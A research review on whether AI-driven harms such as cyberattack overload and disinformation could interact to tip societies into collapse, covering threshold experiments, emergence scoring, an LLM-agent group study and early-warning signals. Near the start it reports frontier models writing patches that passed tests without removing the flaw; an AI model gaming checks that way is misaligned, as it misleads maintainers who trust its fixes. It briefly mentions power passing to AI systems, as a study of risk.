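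AI could also do some of the repairs. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six complex software flaws (*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). The models seldom fixed a flaw completely without changing the program's other behaviour. They often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause.

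Poor repairs create more work. If 30% of repairs led to another flaw that needed fixing, 100 repairs would lead to 30 more, then 9, and so on, for a total of about 143. This would amplify the work but fall well short of a runaway loop. The six flaws in the test were also unusually hard, and newer models have replaced both of the models tested. Careful checking seems to help more than speed. KIberblick runs its own small AI-assisted search and verifies every finding before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed the flaws in 80% of its 120 reports.

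The case supports the part of Bales's mechanism in which AI produces work faster than people can handle it, though here the work comes from an effort to make software safer. The mechanism also requires that this overload make some other harm worse. Researchers could test this by checking whether projects that receive many AI reports take longer to fix the flaws that attackers are using. Even a clear delay would be evidence only about software maintainers, not about hospitals, courts or election officials.

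### False stories and distrust

The second pair is disinformation and distrust. Bales suggests that people who feel alienated by inequality might believe false stories more readily, and that false stories might reduce their trust in reliable sources. If both are true, each harm would make the other worse.

Bales's evidence is mostly about disinformation alone. Several studies found that text written by language models is about as persuasive as text written by people. It was still unclear when Bales finished the paper in February 2025 whether tailoring a message to its reader makes it much more persuasive. Disinformation campaigns had probably had little effect on election outcomes by then. That counts against a strong first link in the loop, though Bales warns that this could change as AI improves. None of this evidence shows whether the same false story has a larger effect on people who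 already distrust the news, which we would need to know to measure the interaction.

Distrust could make false stories more or less harmful. Someone who distrusts newspapers may believe a fabricated story because no correction will persuade them, while someone who distrusts everything may ignore the story too. In a society full of people who distrust everything, false stories might do less damage, but an epidemic or a blackout might do more because people would be hard to warn.

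False rumours about banks are a clearer case for a tipping point, because customers who withdraw their money give others a good reason to do the same. Countries have long known about this feedback and have built defences that weaken it. Deposit insurance removes most customers' reason to withdraw, and a central bank can lend to a sound bank that is short of cash. AI would change this if it made rumours so frequent, fast or convincing that these defences stopped working. Judging whether it would requires estimates of how large these effects are, which a plausible story about a bank run doesn't provide.

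### Would a collapse last?

Arnscheidt and colleagues divide global catastrophic risk into hazards, vulnerability, amplification and latent risk, which offers a way to organise these arguments. Hazards are the events and processes that could start a disaster, and vulnerability is whatever makes a system suffer badly from them. Latent risk has no effect now but becomes active in certain future conditions. For example, a hospital group that stops training staff to work without computers loses nothing until the computers fail.

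In these terms, Bales and Kasirzadeh describe harms that are hazards themselves and also increase vulnerability to other hazards. Arnscheidt and colleagues agree that AI could contribute to a catastrophe in this way well before it matches human intelligence, but they cite Kasirzadeh for the point, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. They also say their framework isn't a complete causal model, and that focusing on whole systems can obscure the choices of the people and companies that create the hazards. Most research on how crises spread through the global system has been about smaller disasters, and work on harmful social tipping points has mostly been about climate change.

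A global collapse is defined here as a rapid change to a state in which the world's economy and institutions can no longer provide for most people's basic material needs. Researchers broadly agree that a particular hazard may start a collapse, but that feedback within the system then drives it. AI research has less evidence for this feedback than for any other part of the argument.

It is also unclear whether people could recover. The Industrial Revolution depended partly on easily reached coal and oil, most of which is now gone, but survivors could salvage metal from ruined cities more easily than earlier people could mine it. A small, scattered population might struggle to cooperate and could die out even if the Earth were still habitable.

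Sienicki and Sienicki argue that the permanence of a collapse needs its own explanation. People live in many places and can adapt, and past disasters have killed enormous numbers without ending civilisation everywhere. But recovery from those disasters doesn't guarantee recovery from the next. A society might still have engineers, equipment and knowledge but be unable to get them where they are needed, because communications are down and nobody trusts official instructions. Even so, if a country has not recovered after ten years, it could still recover later, so the delay alone doesn't show that the collapse is permanent.

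Their way of counting the risk separates these questions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe for civilisation, and that one such catastrophe in ten would lead to a permanent loss. The chance of a permanent loss through catastrophe is then 1%. If there is also a 2% chance that people gradually lose control of their future without any catastrophe, the total is 3%. In this example, a government that prevented every catastrophe would remove only a third of the risk of permanent loss. The first two of Bales's three routes could belong to the other two-thirds, since power could become permanently concentrated, or pass to AI systems, without a catastrophe.

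## How could one find a threshold among interacting AI harms?

Nobody has measured a threshold at which AI-driven harms would tip a society. Researchers can look for thresholds in smaller systems, such as a team of AI agents or a simulated market, where they can control the amount of each stressor. Steep curves, small systems and pass-or-fail scores can all produce a sharp rise in harm, so a sharp rise alone isn't enough to show a threshold. Five tests, done in order, rule out these other explanations.

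### Five tests

The search for a threshold starts with a grid of attack levels. Suppose a researcher can set the daily number of attacks on hospitals and on banks, and the security team can clear 10 incidents a day. For each combination, the table gives the average time from an incident's arrival to its repair.

| Hospital attacks a day | 2 bank attacks | 4 bank attacks | 6 bank attacks | 8 bank attacks |
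|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours | no limit |
| 4 | 6 hours | 12 hours | no limit | no limit |
| 6 | 12 hours | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| 8 | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The boundary of the safe region is diagonal because both kinds of attack use up the same capacity. A horizontal or vertical boundary would mean that only one kind of attack mattered, so there would be no joint threshold. A researcher who varied only the hospital attacks would find a limit of 8 a day or 4 a day, depending on how many banks were under attack at the time, and might mistake that limit for a fixed property of the team.

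A smooth curve can look as if it has a threshold when there are few measurements. If harm equals the square of the load, loads of 0, 5 and 10 do 0, 25 and 100 units of harm. Two straight lines that meet at 5 fit these three points perfectly, although the true curve has no break. A measurement at 7.5 can distinguish the two, because the lines predict 62.5 units of harm and the smooth curve predicts 56.25. If results typically vary by 10 units from one run to the next, it would take about 25 runs at that load to see the difference clearly. Researchers should therefore fit both kinds of curve to some of the measurements and check which predicts the rest better. If the smooth curve does just as well, the data give no reason to believe in a threshold.

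Repeating the experiment in larger systems shows whether the jump gets sharper. A collective transition usually gets sharper as the system grows, while an ordinary smooth response stays equally wide. But a pass-or-fail score for the whole group also gets sharper, even if the agents don't interact. Suppose each agent fails independently and the group counts as failed when more than half of its agents fail. In a group of 100, the chance of group failure rises from 10% to 90% as the agents' individual failure rate rises from about 44% to 56%. In a group of 10,000, the same rise happens between 49.4% and 50.6%. At both sizes, the share of agents that fail rises in proportion to the individual failure rate, so the sharpening is evidence of a collective transition only if that share also jumps.

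A jump that passes these tests may still be reversible, so the researcher next lowers the stress to look for hysteresis. If the system recovers only at a lower stress than the one at which it failed, the researcher raises and lowers the stress again, more slowly. A gap between the two stress levels that comes only from inertia shrinks, and if it closes, there is no hysteresis in the range tested.

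Finally, a researcher who tries enough curves, sizes and scores will find a threshold in random noise. To guard against this, they can predict the threshold from measurements of the system's parts, write down what result would refute the prediction, and only then run the whole system.

### What the tests cost

A grid that tests every combination of stressors is practical for two stressors but not for ten. If each of ten stressors is either present or absent, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, including 45 pairs and 120 triples. Testing only two levels can't show where along a range the harm jumps, and testing five levels of each stressor would require nearly 10 million combinations.

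A fractional design runs only a chosen part of the combinations. This saves runs but has a drawback. Suppose, for example, that A and B do 10 units of harm together and none separately, and that C does nothing. A full design has eight runs, and the fractional design has four.

| A | B | C | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | present | 0 |
| present | absent | absent | 0 |
| absent | present | absent | 0 |
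| present | present | present | 10 |

The average harm is 5 in the runs with C and 0 in the runs without it, so C looks harmful. The same is true of A and B. An analyst who assumed no interactions would conclude that each stressor adds 5 units of harm.

Larger fractions avoid this mistake. For ten stressors, a well-chosen eighth of the combinations, or 128 runs, can separate all ten single effects and all 45 pair interactions from one another, but only if interactions among three or more stressors are negligible. That assumption is risky in a search for thresholds.

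Testing random sets of stressors, as Rillig's group did on soil, also reduces the number of runs needed. If each run applies five of the ten stressors at random, a given pair appears in about 22% of runs, or four to five out of 20. That may be enough to see whether harm grows with the number of stressors, but not to measure each of the 45 pairwise interactions.

Each measurement also needs enough repetition, and interactions need more than single effects do. Gelman (2023) makes this argument in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. Suppose a stressor adds 15 units of harm without a second stressor and 25 with it. Its average effect, or main effect, is 20. The interaction is the difference between the two effects, 10.

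To estimate the main effect from N runs, the researcher compares the half with the stressor to the half without it. The standard error, which measures the likely size of the chance error, is 2σ/√N, where σ is the spread of results among similar runs. The interaction is a difference between two differences, each comparing two quarters of the runs, so its standard error is 4σ/√N. The interaction is half as large as the main effect and has twice the standard error, so its ratio of effect to error is a quarter of the main effect's. Halving an error takes four times as many runs, so raising that ratio fourfold takes 16 times as many. If 200 runs were enough for the main effect, the interaction would need 3,200.

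An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect would have only a 10% chance of detecting this interaction. When it did, its estimate of the interaction would on average be more than three times too large.

The factor of 16 applies when the four groups of runs are equally large and equally variable, and the interaction is half the size of the main effect. The factor changes if the interaction is larger or smaller relative to the main effect.

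| Effect when the second stressor is absent | Effect when it is present | Main effect | Interaction | Runs needed, compared with the main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 | the same |

The number of runs needed also depends on how the main effect is defined. If it is the effect of the first stressor when the second is absent, detecting an interaction half that size takes 8 times as many runs as detecting the main effect.

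The last row of the table describes a stressor that is harmless alone, so the most dramatic interactions are the easiest to detect. If a small experiment finds no such interaction, that is fair evidence against one at the levels tested, but hardly any evidence against a mild interaction. Testing many pairs can also produce false positives. If none of the 45 pairs interacted, a researcher using the usual 5% significance standard would still expect about two false discoveries.

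### How many conditions does a failure need?

Testing would take much less work if failures usually needed only two or three conditions. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared the results with earlier studies. In one of those studies, of 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to analyse, testing every pair of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. In early versions of a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and no failure needed more than six.

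The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has continued this research. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports involved six variables or fewer.

Testers can therefore try to cover every small combination of conditions, such as every pair, instead of every possible combination. This takes few tests because each test covers many pairs at once. For ten stressors that are each present or absent, six tests are enough to cover every pair. One test has all ten absent. Each stressor is present in a different set of three of the other five tests, and there are exactly ten such sets. Any two stressors then occur together at least once, and each occurs at least once without the other.

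The six tests can show that some pair causes a failure, but not which one. Each of the five mixed tests has six stressors, so a failure in one leaves 15 pairs to check. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance, but notes that even this doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

The pattern may not hold for overloaded institutions, which fail because their total workload is too high rather than because of the few particular conditions that often make a program fail. Suppose ten kinds of attack each bring 1.05 incidents a day to a team that can clear 10. The team can handle any nine kinds, which bring 9.45 incidents, but not all ten, which bring 10.5. A tester who tried every combination of up to six kinds would never see the team fail. The tester would learn more by recording the delay, which grows from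 2.7 hours with one kind to 6.5 hours with six.

Kuhn and colleagues add that covering small combinations may work less well for software whose failures depend on the order of events. Order can matter for AI harms too, since a false story about a hospital may do more damage after a break-in than before it.

### Jumps that come from the scoring

A pass-or-fail score can also make a threshold appear where there is none. In the early 2020s, for example, researchers reported that larger language models suddenly had "emergent abilities", such as multi-digit arithmetic, that small models seemed to lack. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring caused many of these jumps.

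If a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all L digits right with probability p^L. For a ten-digit answer, this gives:

| Chance that each digit is right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
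| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

If a multi-digit answer counts only when every digit is correct, a model that improves from 50% to 70% accuracy per digit appears to have learnt almost nothing, while one that improves from 80% to 99% appears to have made a breakthrough. The same arithmetic would apply to a hospital that counts as open only if all ten of its computer systems work.

Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the arithmetic of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by how far each answer was from the correct one, and the sudden improvement with model size became gradual. Even on the original all-or-nothing score, the small models did better than chance when tested on more questions. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores.

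Later researchers found that some jumps remain under continuous scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models by the probability they gave to the correct answer. On two sets of exam questions, performance improved markedly only after a model's training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell below a certain level.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models of different sizes. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting values. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, those that could add numbers longer than any in their training data and those that could not. The clusters still appeared when performance was measured with a continuous score. The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size, but a researcher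 who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed ten training runs for each of five model sizes. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct next item stayed very low and then jumped between one saved version of the model and the next, at a time that varied from run to run. The researchers then copied attention patterns, which determine the earlier items a model draws on, from the version after the jump into the version before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the jump reflected a change inside the model and not just in its score.

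The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of score explains some but not all reported jumps. As a simple check, *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes rescoring the same outputs with a continuous measure to see whether the jump remains.

Experiments on AI harms need both a continuous score and the result of every run. A researcher who records only "collapse" or "no collapse" might see a jump even when severity rises smoothly, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' simulated market. Averaging the runs could also hide jumps that happen at different points in different groups.

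### A prediction that failed

In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, Fukushima (2026) tried to predict a threshold for groups of AI agents before running them. The study also shows how existing data can contain a false tipping point.

Another team had published records of 6,400 groups, each with 32 agents that discussed a factual question for eight rounds. A graph of the chance that a group ended with the right answer against the share of its agents that started with it looks like a tipping curve. The graph would slope upward even if the discussions changed no agent's answer, because the groups discussed different questions. On easier questions, more agents start out right and the group is more likely to end up right.

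Differences between questions accounted for 50% to 99.5% of the variation in starting opinions, depending on the model. Among groups that discussed the same question, the correlation between starting opinion and outcome was only 0.04 to 0.27. On one easy question, all 32 groups that started with about 15% of agents right ended up right. Groups that started with about 40% right on different questions almost always ended up with opposite answers. The point where the curve crosses 50% is therefore not a tipping point for any of these groups.

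In a new experiment, Fukushima assigned the starting opinions at random, which removes this problem. Thirty-two agents, all copies of Meta's small model Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether a claim about the climate was true. Each agent read messages from only some of the others.

Fukushima sent 31,824 queries to single agents, varying the messages that came with the claim. An agent's answer depended on its leaning before reading any messages and on the influence of each message, which weakened as the number of messages grew. From these measurements, Fukushima calculated how the share of agents with the right answer would change from round to round. If agents read fewer than 6.4 messages on average, no group should get stuck on the wrong answer, whatever its starting opinions.

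Fukushima recorded the prediction in a timestamped local file, not in a public registry, and then ran 1,414 group discussions. The criterion set beforehand applied to groups in which at most a quarter of the agents started out right. The threshold would be the point at which fewer than 20% of these groups ended up wrong. When agents read about ten messages, 98% of these groups ended up wrong. Reading fewer messages helped, as predicted, but 75% still ended up wrong when agents read about four, far above the 20% limit. Even when 24 of the 32 agents started out right, only 28% to 45% of groups ended up right.

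The main cause was the wording of the claims. Fukushima measured the agents' leaning on 17 claims, then ran the groups on four others. In log-odds, where 0 means a 50% chance of a right answer and higher is better, the average leaning was 0.94 for the 17 claims but only 0.16 to 0.55 for the four. Messages for the wrong side pushed harder than messages for the right side, so four messages on each side produced a net push of about −0.8. By these figures, an agent would pick the right answer 53% of the time for a claim with the average leaning of the 17, but only 35% to 44% of the time for the four claims in the experiment.

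The length of the discussions also mattered. The threshold of 6.4 messages describes where groups settle in the long run, but the discussions lasted only eight rounds, and groups change slowly near a threshold. When Fukushima simulated eight rounds with the original, mistaken leaning, the results met the 20% criterion only when agents read about five messages. The experiment would therefore have missed the predicted threshold even if the leaning had been right. But the short discussions can't explain the whole failure, because at about four messages the same simulation predicted that 0.1% of groups with a bad start would end up wrong, while 75% did in the experiment.

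When it used each claim's own leaning, the same method came much closer. It predicted that 93% to 100% of the groups with a bad start would end up wrong, depending on how many messages the agents read, and 75% to 99% did. Fukushima made these calculations after the group runs, but used only data from single agents. When most agents started out right, groups usually did slightly better than predicted. In a second set of runs, the groups got one claim wrong that the method had predicted they would get right.

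Another experiment showed that the leaning came from the model's tendency to agree with whatever a claim asserted, whether or not it was true. Fukushima rewrote the four false claims to say the opposite, which made agreeing the right answer. By the end, 98% to 100% of the agents were right, compared with 0% to 43% for the original wording.

Fukushima then repeated the procedure with Qwen3 8B, a small model from Alibaba. For one claim, the method predicted that about 70% of a group's agents would need to start out right for the group to end up right, and the observed figure was between 69% and 75%. In a larger test with eight claims and two levels of reading, the method correctly predicted in 15 of 16 conditions whether a group would always end up right, would always end up wrong, or would have an outcome that depended on its start. In the 11 conditions where the start decided the outcome,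 the predicted tipping point was off by 4 percentage points on average. Fukushima had fixed the rule for choosing the claims beforehand, but later recalculated the predictions with an improved procedure.

Measurements of single agents can locate a group's tipping point, at least for small models that give snap judgements on climate claims. The measurements must cover the claims that the group will actually discuss, and any prediction based on them must allow for how long the discussion will last. Nobody has yet observed the effect that Fukushima originally predicted, in which wrong answers stop winning once agents read few enough messages.

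### What can replace an experiment on a society?

For a whole society, researchers have to rely on weaker methods.

In a natural experiment, chance decides who is exposed to which stressor. Suppose a faulty software update disables hospitals in half of a country's regions while a false story about vaccines is spreading in some regions but not others. If the regions are otherwise alike, comparing the four groups measures the interaction directly. But regions with weak institutions might both attract more false stories and recover more slowly, which would mislead researchers as question difficulty did in the public data. Natural experiments also rarely include the many closely spaced levels of stress needed to locate a threshold.

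Incident records cover many more events, but only those that somebody reports. If a security team has time to write up only 10 break-ins a week, its records will level off at 10 however many happen, so harm can appear to stop growing just as the team becomes overloaded. A new law requiring companies to report break-ins could make the records jump without any change in the number of attacks. Records also tend to leave out occasions when two stressors coincided and nothing went wrong, which are the evidence against an interaction.

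Researchers can run all five tests in a simulation, including reversing the stress, but the results depend on the feedback programmers put in. A simulated society with strong enough reinforcing feedback will have a tipping point whether or not real societies do. Simulations are therefore more useful for working out what a threshold would look like in real data, and which unknown link matters most, than for showing that a threshold exists.

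### Links that experts estimate

When nobody has measured how strongly one part of a system affects another, researchers can ask experts. Climate scientists have done this for parts of the Earth system that can pass a tipping point, such as ice sheets. In a survey published in 2009, experts judged that the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet would multiply the chance of the Greenland ice sheet tipping by between 1 (no effect) and 2.

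Bara, Wunderling and Barfuss (2026), in *A risk assessment framework for interacting tipping elements*, built a model of eight tipping elements and the El Niño climate cycle, using links that go back partly to this survey. Each element is either intact or degraded. An intact element has its own yearly chance of collapse, which rises with global temperature, and its links to other elements change that chance:

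chance of collapse = own chance × (1 + harmful links) / (1 + protective links)

Each link's effect is proportional to the probability that the neighbour it comes from has degraded. In an example with invented numbers, an element has a 1% chance of collapse on its own and one harmful link of strength 1. Its chance of collapse rises to 2% if the neighbour has certainly degraded, and to 1.5% if there is a 50% chance that the neighbour has degraded. Adding a protective link of strength 1 from a second neighbour that has certainly degraded lowers the 2% back to 1%.

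A more recent review had described 19 links, mostly in words such as "strong" or "moderate". Bara and colleagues converted these words into numbers by comparing them with the older survey, a step they acknowledge may have introduced errors. They left out two links because neither the direction nor the strength was clear. They chose a range of plausible values for each of the other 17 and ran the model with 500 sets of values drawn from these ranges.

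On average, the links only slightly increased the expected number of degraded elements, because a few strong protective links offset much of the effect of the more numerous harmful ones. The links affected individual elements much more. In the long run, they raised the risk to the Atlantic current by around 30% at about 3°C of warming and lowered the risk to Arctic sea ice by around 20% at 6°C. Scientists disagree about whether the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet would weaken or stabilise the Atlantic current, so in some versions the links made the current safer.

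The 500 versions show how much the results depend on the strength of the known links, but not how a missing link would change them. Because there are almost no data on recovery, Bara and colleagues also assumed that every element takes ten times as long to recover as to collapse. That assumption alone gives an element with no links a long-run risk of about 91% once warming is far above its threshold.

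Experts on AI harms would have a harder task, because attackers and institutions change their behaviour in ways that ice sheets don't. They could still say which harms are likely to affect each other, in which direction, and how unsure they are. But if a model multiplies the effect of disinformation by exactly 1.37 during a wave of cyberattacks, readers could mistake that figure for a measurement, and nobody has measured this effect.

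Small errors in estimates of how strongly harms affect each other can change whether a model predicts a runaway loop. In the loop that Bales describes, disinformation leads to unemployment, alienation and more disinformation, and the loop runs away if the strengths of its four links multiply to at least 1. Suppose experts put each link between 0.7 and 1.1. At the lowest values, the loop makes an initial harm about 1.3 times as large, and at the highest it runs away. If every value in the range is equally likely and the links are independent, the loop runs away in about 4% of cases. If the experts had said 0.8 to 1.2 instead, the figure would be about 46%. Since nobody can tell 0.9 from 1.0 by judgement alone, researchers can use a model like this to help decide which links to measure first, but not to determine whether the loop would run away.

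## Would there be warning signs, and what follows if there are none?

Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, a pattern scientists call critical slowing down. Officials could in principle detect this warning sign by watching how the system recovers, without knowing what is driving it or where the threshold is.

### Why recovery slows

In the ball-and-valley picture, rising stress flattens the good valley before it disappears, so the slope brings the ball back with less force. The equation dx/dt = c + x − x³ shows by how much. A small disturbance y from a rest point x changes at the rate dy/dt ≈ −(3x² − 1)y, so the recovery rate is 3x² − 1. This is also the slope of the curve x³ − x, so it reaches zero exactly where the good state disappears.

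When a system recovers more slowly from disturbances, its measurements vary more and each is more strongly correlated with the last. Suppose a hospital's repair backlog gets a random push up or down each week, and a share ρ of last week's deviation from normal remains. Slower recovery means a larger ρ. The variance V (the average squared deviation) settles at the level where V equals ρ²V, from the remaining deviation, plus the variance of one push. V is therefore the variance of one push divided by 1 − ρ². At ρ = 0.2, V is 1.04 times the variance of one push, and at ρ = 0.9 it is 5.3 times. The correlation between one week's deviation and the next is ρ itself, so it also rises as recovery slows.

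*Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) gives the corresponding formulas for a system that changes continuously. With recovery rate r and random shocks of strength σ, the variance is σ²/(2r), and the correlation between measurements Δt apart is e^(−rΔt). The table applies these formulas to the good state, with measurements 0.5 time units apart.

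| Stress c | Recovery rate | Time to halve a disturbance | Variance, relative to c = −0.5 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.26 | 0.21 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.35 | 1.6 | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.8 | 0.65 |
| 0.385 | 0 | no recovery | no limit | 1 |

The last row is a limit that no real system would reach, because random shocks would push it over the ridge first.

### A lake and ten beehives

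Warning signals have appeared in experiments. In a 2011 study, Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a lake over three years and left a neighbouring lake alone for comparison. The signals appeared in the first lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing.

Warning signs were much less useful in a study of honeybees. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, analysed temperatures from ten hives in northern Italy, recorded every 20 minutes in 2018. Five colonies had heavy infestations of a parasitic mite and eventually collapsed. Beekeepers treated the other five, which survived.

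Variance and correlation often rose in the collapsing colonies, as the theory predicts, but they often rose in the healthy ones too. The researchers scored how well each indicator told the two groups apart, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Variance scored 0.32 with daily averages and 0.53 with the full data, while correlation scored 0.48 and 0.38. A fall in the average temperature did better, at 0.57 and 0.66, though ten hives are too few to rely on the exact figures.

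Hive temperature is an imperfect measure of a colony's strength, which partly explains the result. But Proverbio and colleagues also simulated colonies whose strength they could observe directly. With a year of data, they found no lasting, statistically significant signal, however often they took measurements. With a 27-year record, they could detect signals only after about four years, which is far too late to help a beekeeper.

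### How the signals fail

A single large shock can tip a system into a different state even while the system still recovers quickly from small shocks. Abrams and colleagues note that neither this kind of tipping nor tipping caused by fast change produces critical slowing down.

Fast change can also delay the warning signal when the old state does disappear. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, simulated 10,000 runs in which a stress rose steadily past a tipping point. Variance and correlation rose steeply only long after the old state had disappeared. False alarms are another problem when fast change causes the tipping. In a simple model of an Atlantic current, *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) found that the usual indicators tended to flag runs that never tipped.

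The most common difficulty is probably that records are too short. The standard error of a measured correlation is roughly √((1 − ρ²)/n), where ρ is the correlation and n is the number of measurements. In the table, the correlation rises from 0.20 to 0.37 as c goes from −0.5 to 0. For that difference to be twice its standard error, a researcher needs about 250 measurements at each level of stress. At one measurement a week, that takes almost five years at each level.

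Researchers can also mislead themselves by testing the signals only on systems that collapsed. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated animal populations that die out if they fall below a certain size. Conditions never got worse, so no tipping point was approaching, but 266 of the populations died out by chance. These were more likely than the rest to show rising variance and correlation beforehand, because the run of bad luck that wipes out a population looks like slow recovery.

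A historian who collected past collapses and checked them for warning signals would therefore find too many signals. Experiments avoid this error if they count every run, including those that didn't collapse. In the same simulations, a method designed specifically to detect a steady approach to a tipping point gave no false alarms, although Boettiger and Hastings don't think it is immune to the error.

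When collapses are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose 10 of 1,000 institutions are approaching a tipping point, and a signal appears in 80% of those and in 20% of the others. It appears in 8 institutions that are approaching a tipping point and 198 that are not, so only about 4% of the alarms are correct.

Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) point out in *Early warning signals* that recovery can also slow down without any tipping point. For example, if arrivals rise from 8 to 9 a day for the security team that can clear 10 incidents a day, the variance of its backlog rises from 20 to 90, but the team would recover if arrivals fell again. A manager would still want that warning, even though it isn't evidence of a tipping point.

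### Dating the collapse of an ocean current

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south, which keeps north-western Europe mild. Instruments have measured it continuously only since 2004, so Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used sea-surface temperatures south of Greenland from 1870 to 2020 instead. The variance and correlation of these temperatures had risen above their earlier range by about 1970. Assuming that the stress on the current keeps growing at a constant rate, they estimated that it would reach its tipping point around 2057.

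Their preprint gives a 95% range of 2034 to 2128. *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (Smolders, 2024) cites the same central date with a range of 2025 to 2095. *Collasso AMOC, punto di non ritorno e gelo sull'Europa* (Ruggieri, 2026) quotes Peter Ditlevsen as calling 2060 to 2070 the most likely window, with another 30 years before the current stops completely.

Even perfect measurements of the recovery rate would not be enough to predict when the threshold will be crossed. In the equation above, the rate is 3.26 at c = −0.5 and 2.00 at c = 0. A straight line through these two points reaches zero at c = 0.79, about twice the true threshold of 0.385. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen use a model in which the square of the rate falls linearly, which is accurate near this kind of tipping point. With the same two measurements, that model gives a threshold of 0.30, which is too low.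 With measurements at 0 and 0.3, it gives 0.37, which is much closer. The method therefore works best when there is little time left, and predicting the date also requires knowing how fast the stress will grow.

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested the method on simulated data from a system that cannot tip. It still always gave a date, because it assumes that a tipping point exists. When they applied it to other records of sea-surface temperature, the dates ranged from the 2000s to the 3000s, depending on the record. With other ways of representing the current, some dates were later than the year 4700 or infinitely far off. Allowing for these uncertainties, they put the range at 2050 to infinity.

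Part of the rise in variance may come from how scientists prepared the data. The record used for the 2057 estimate has few measurements from the 19th century, and the method used to fill the gaps smoothed out some of the natural variation. As measurements became more common, the variance rose even where the ocean had not changed.

Ben-Yami and colleagues still think that slowing down can show a loss of stability, and some evidence supports this. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014) found warning signals before the current collapsed in a full climate model. In *No critical slowing down in the Atlantic Overturning Circulation* (Boers, 2026), none of 27 climate models showed slowing in the sea-surface index between 1850 and 2014, although the observations do. Boers argues that the observed slowing therefore probably reflects a change in the current, since nothing else in the models produces it.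 This argument rules out only the processes that the models include.

Other simulations are less encouraging. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) compared 50,000 simulated runs in which the current collapsed with 50,000 in which it didn't. Two hundred years before the collapse, the usual indicators could not be used to distinguish the two groups. There may also be no fixed level of warming at which the current collapses. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor* (2026), its survival could depend on how fast warming occurs.

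In June 2026, 61 experts met to discuss the possible collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation. They broadly agreed that the current will weaken as the climate warms, and that statistical warning signals are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation*). They disagreed about whether the current has already weakened and whether it could tip under realistic warming. *The AMOC is weakening* (Caesar, 2026) concludes that the evidence strongly supports the view that the current is already slowing. But it could slow without reaching a tipping point.

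Lohmann describes a "catch-22". These signals are appealing because they don't require a realistic model of the system, but without such a model, they can't show whether a large collapse or a minor rearrangement is coming.

### When the second stressor arrives suddenly

Even a good monitoring system can fail to give warning when stressors combine. Suppose again that c starts at −0.5 and two stressors each add 0.5. With one present, c is 0 and the system takes 0.35 units of time to halve a small disturbance, up from 0.21 but still far from a standstill. If the second stressor grew gradually, recovery would slow much further before the good state disappeared at c = 0.385. If it arrives all at once, c jumps from 0 to 0.5, skipping the range in which the alarm would have sounded.

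Officials could still save the system by removing the second stressor within about 5 units of time. But if they measure twice per unit, they will have only ten measurements by then, and as we saw, detecting even a moderate change in correlation takes hundreds. They would do better to watch x itself, which rises from −1 to −0.7 in little more than one unit. This fits the result for the beehives, where the average temperature was a better guide than its fluctuations.

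They should also watch for the second stressor. Abrams and colleagues warn that a system may approach a tipping point while each stress changes only modestly. For example, a ministry that has just lost half its security staff could treat a moderate rise in attacks as an emergency, even though its computers have been running normally.

### What could be watched

For AI-driven harms, useful records might include how long it takes to fix a software flaw after it is reported, and how long it takes to correct a false story after it appears. Companies could also record how long a group of AI agents takes to return to normal after an incident. Nobody seems to have tested whether any of these times gets longer before a collapse.

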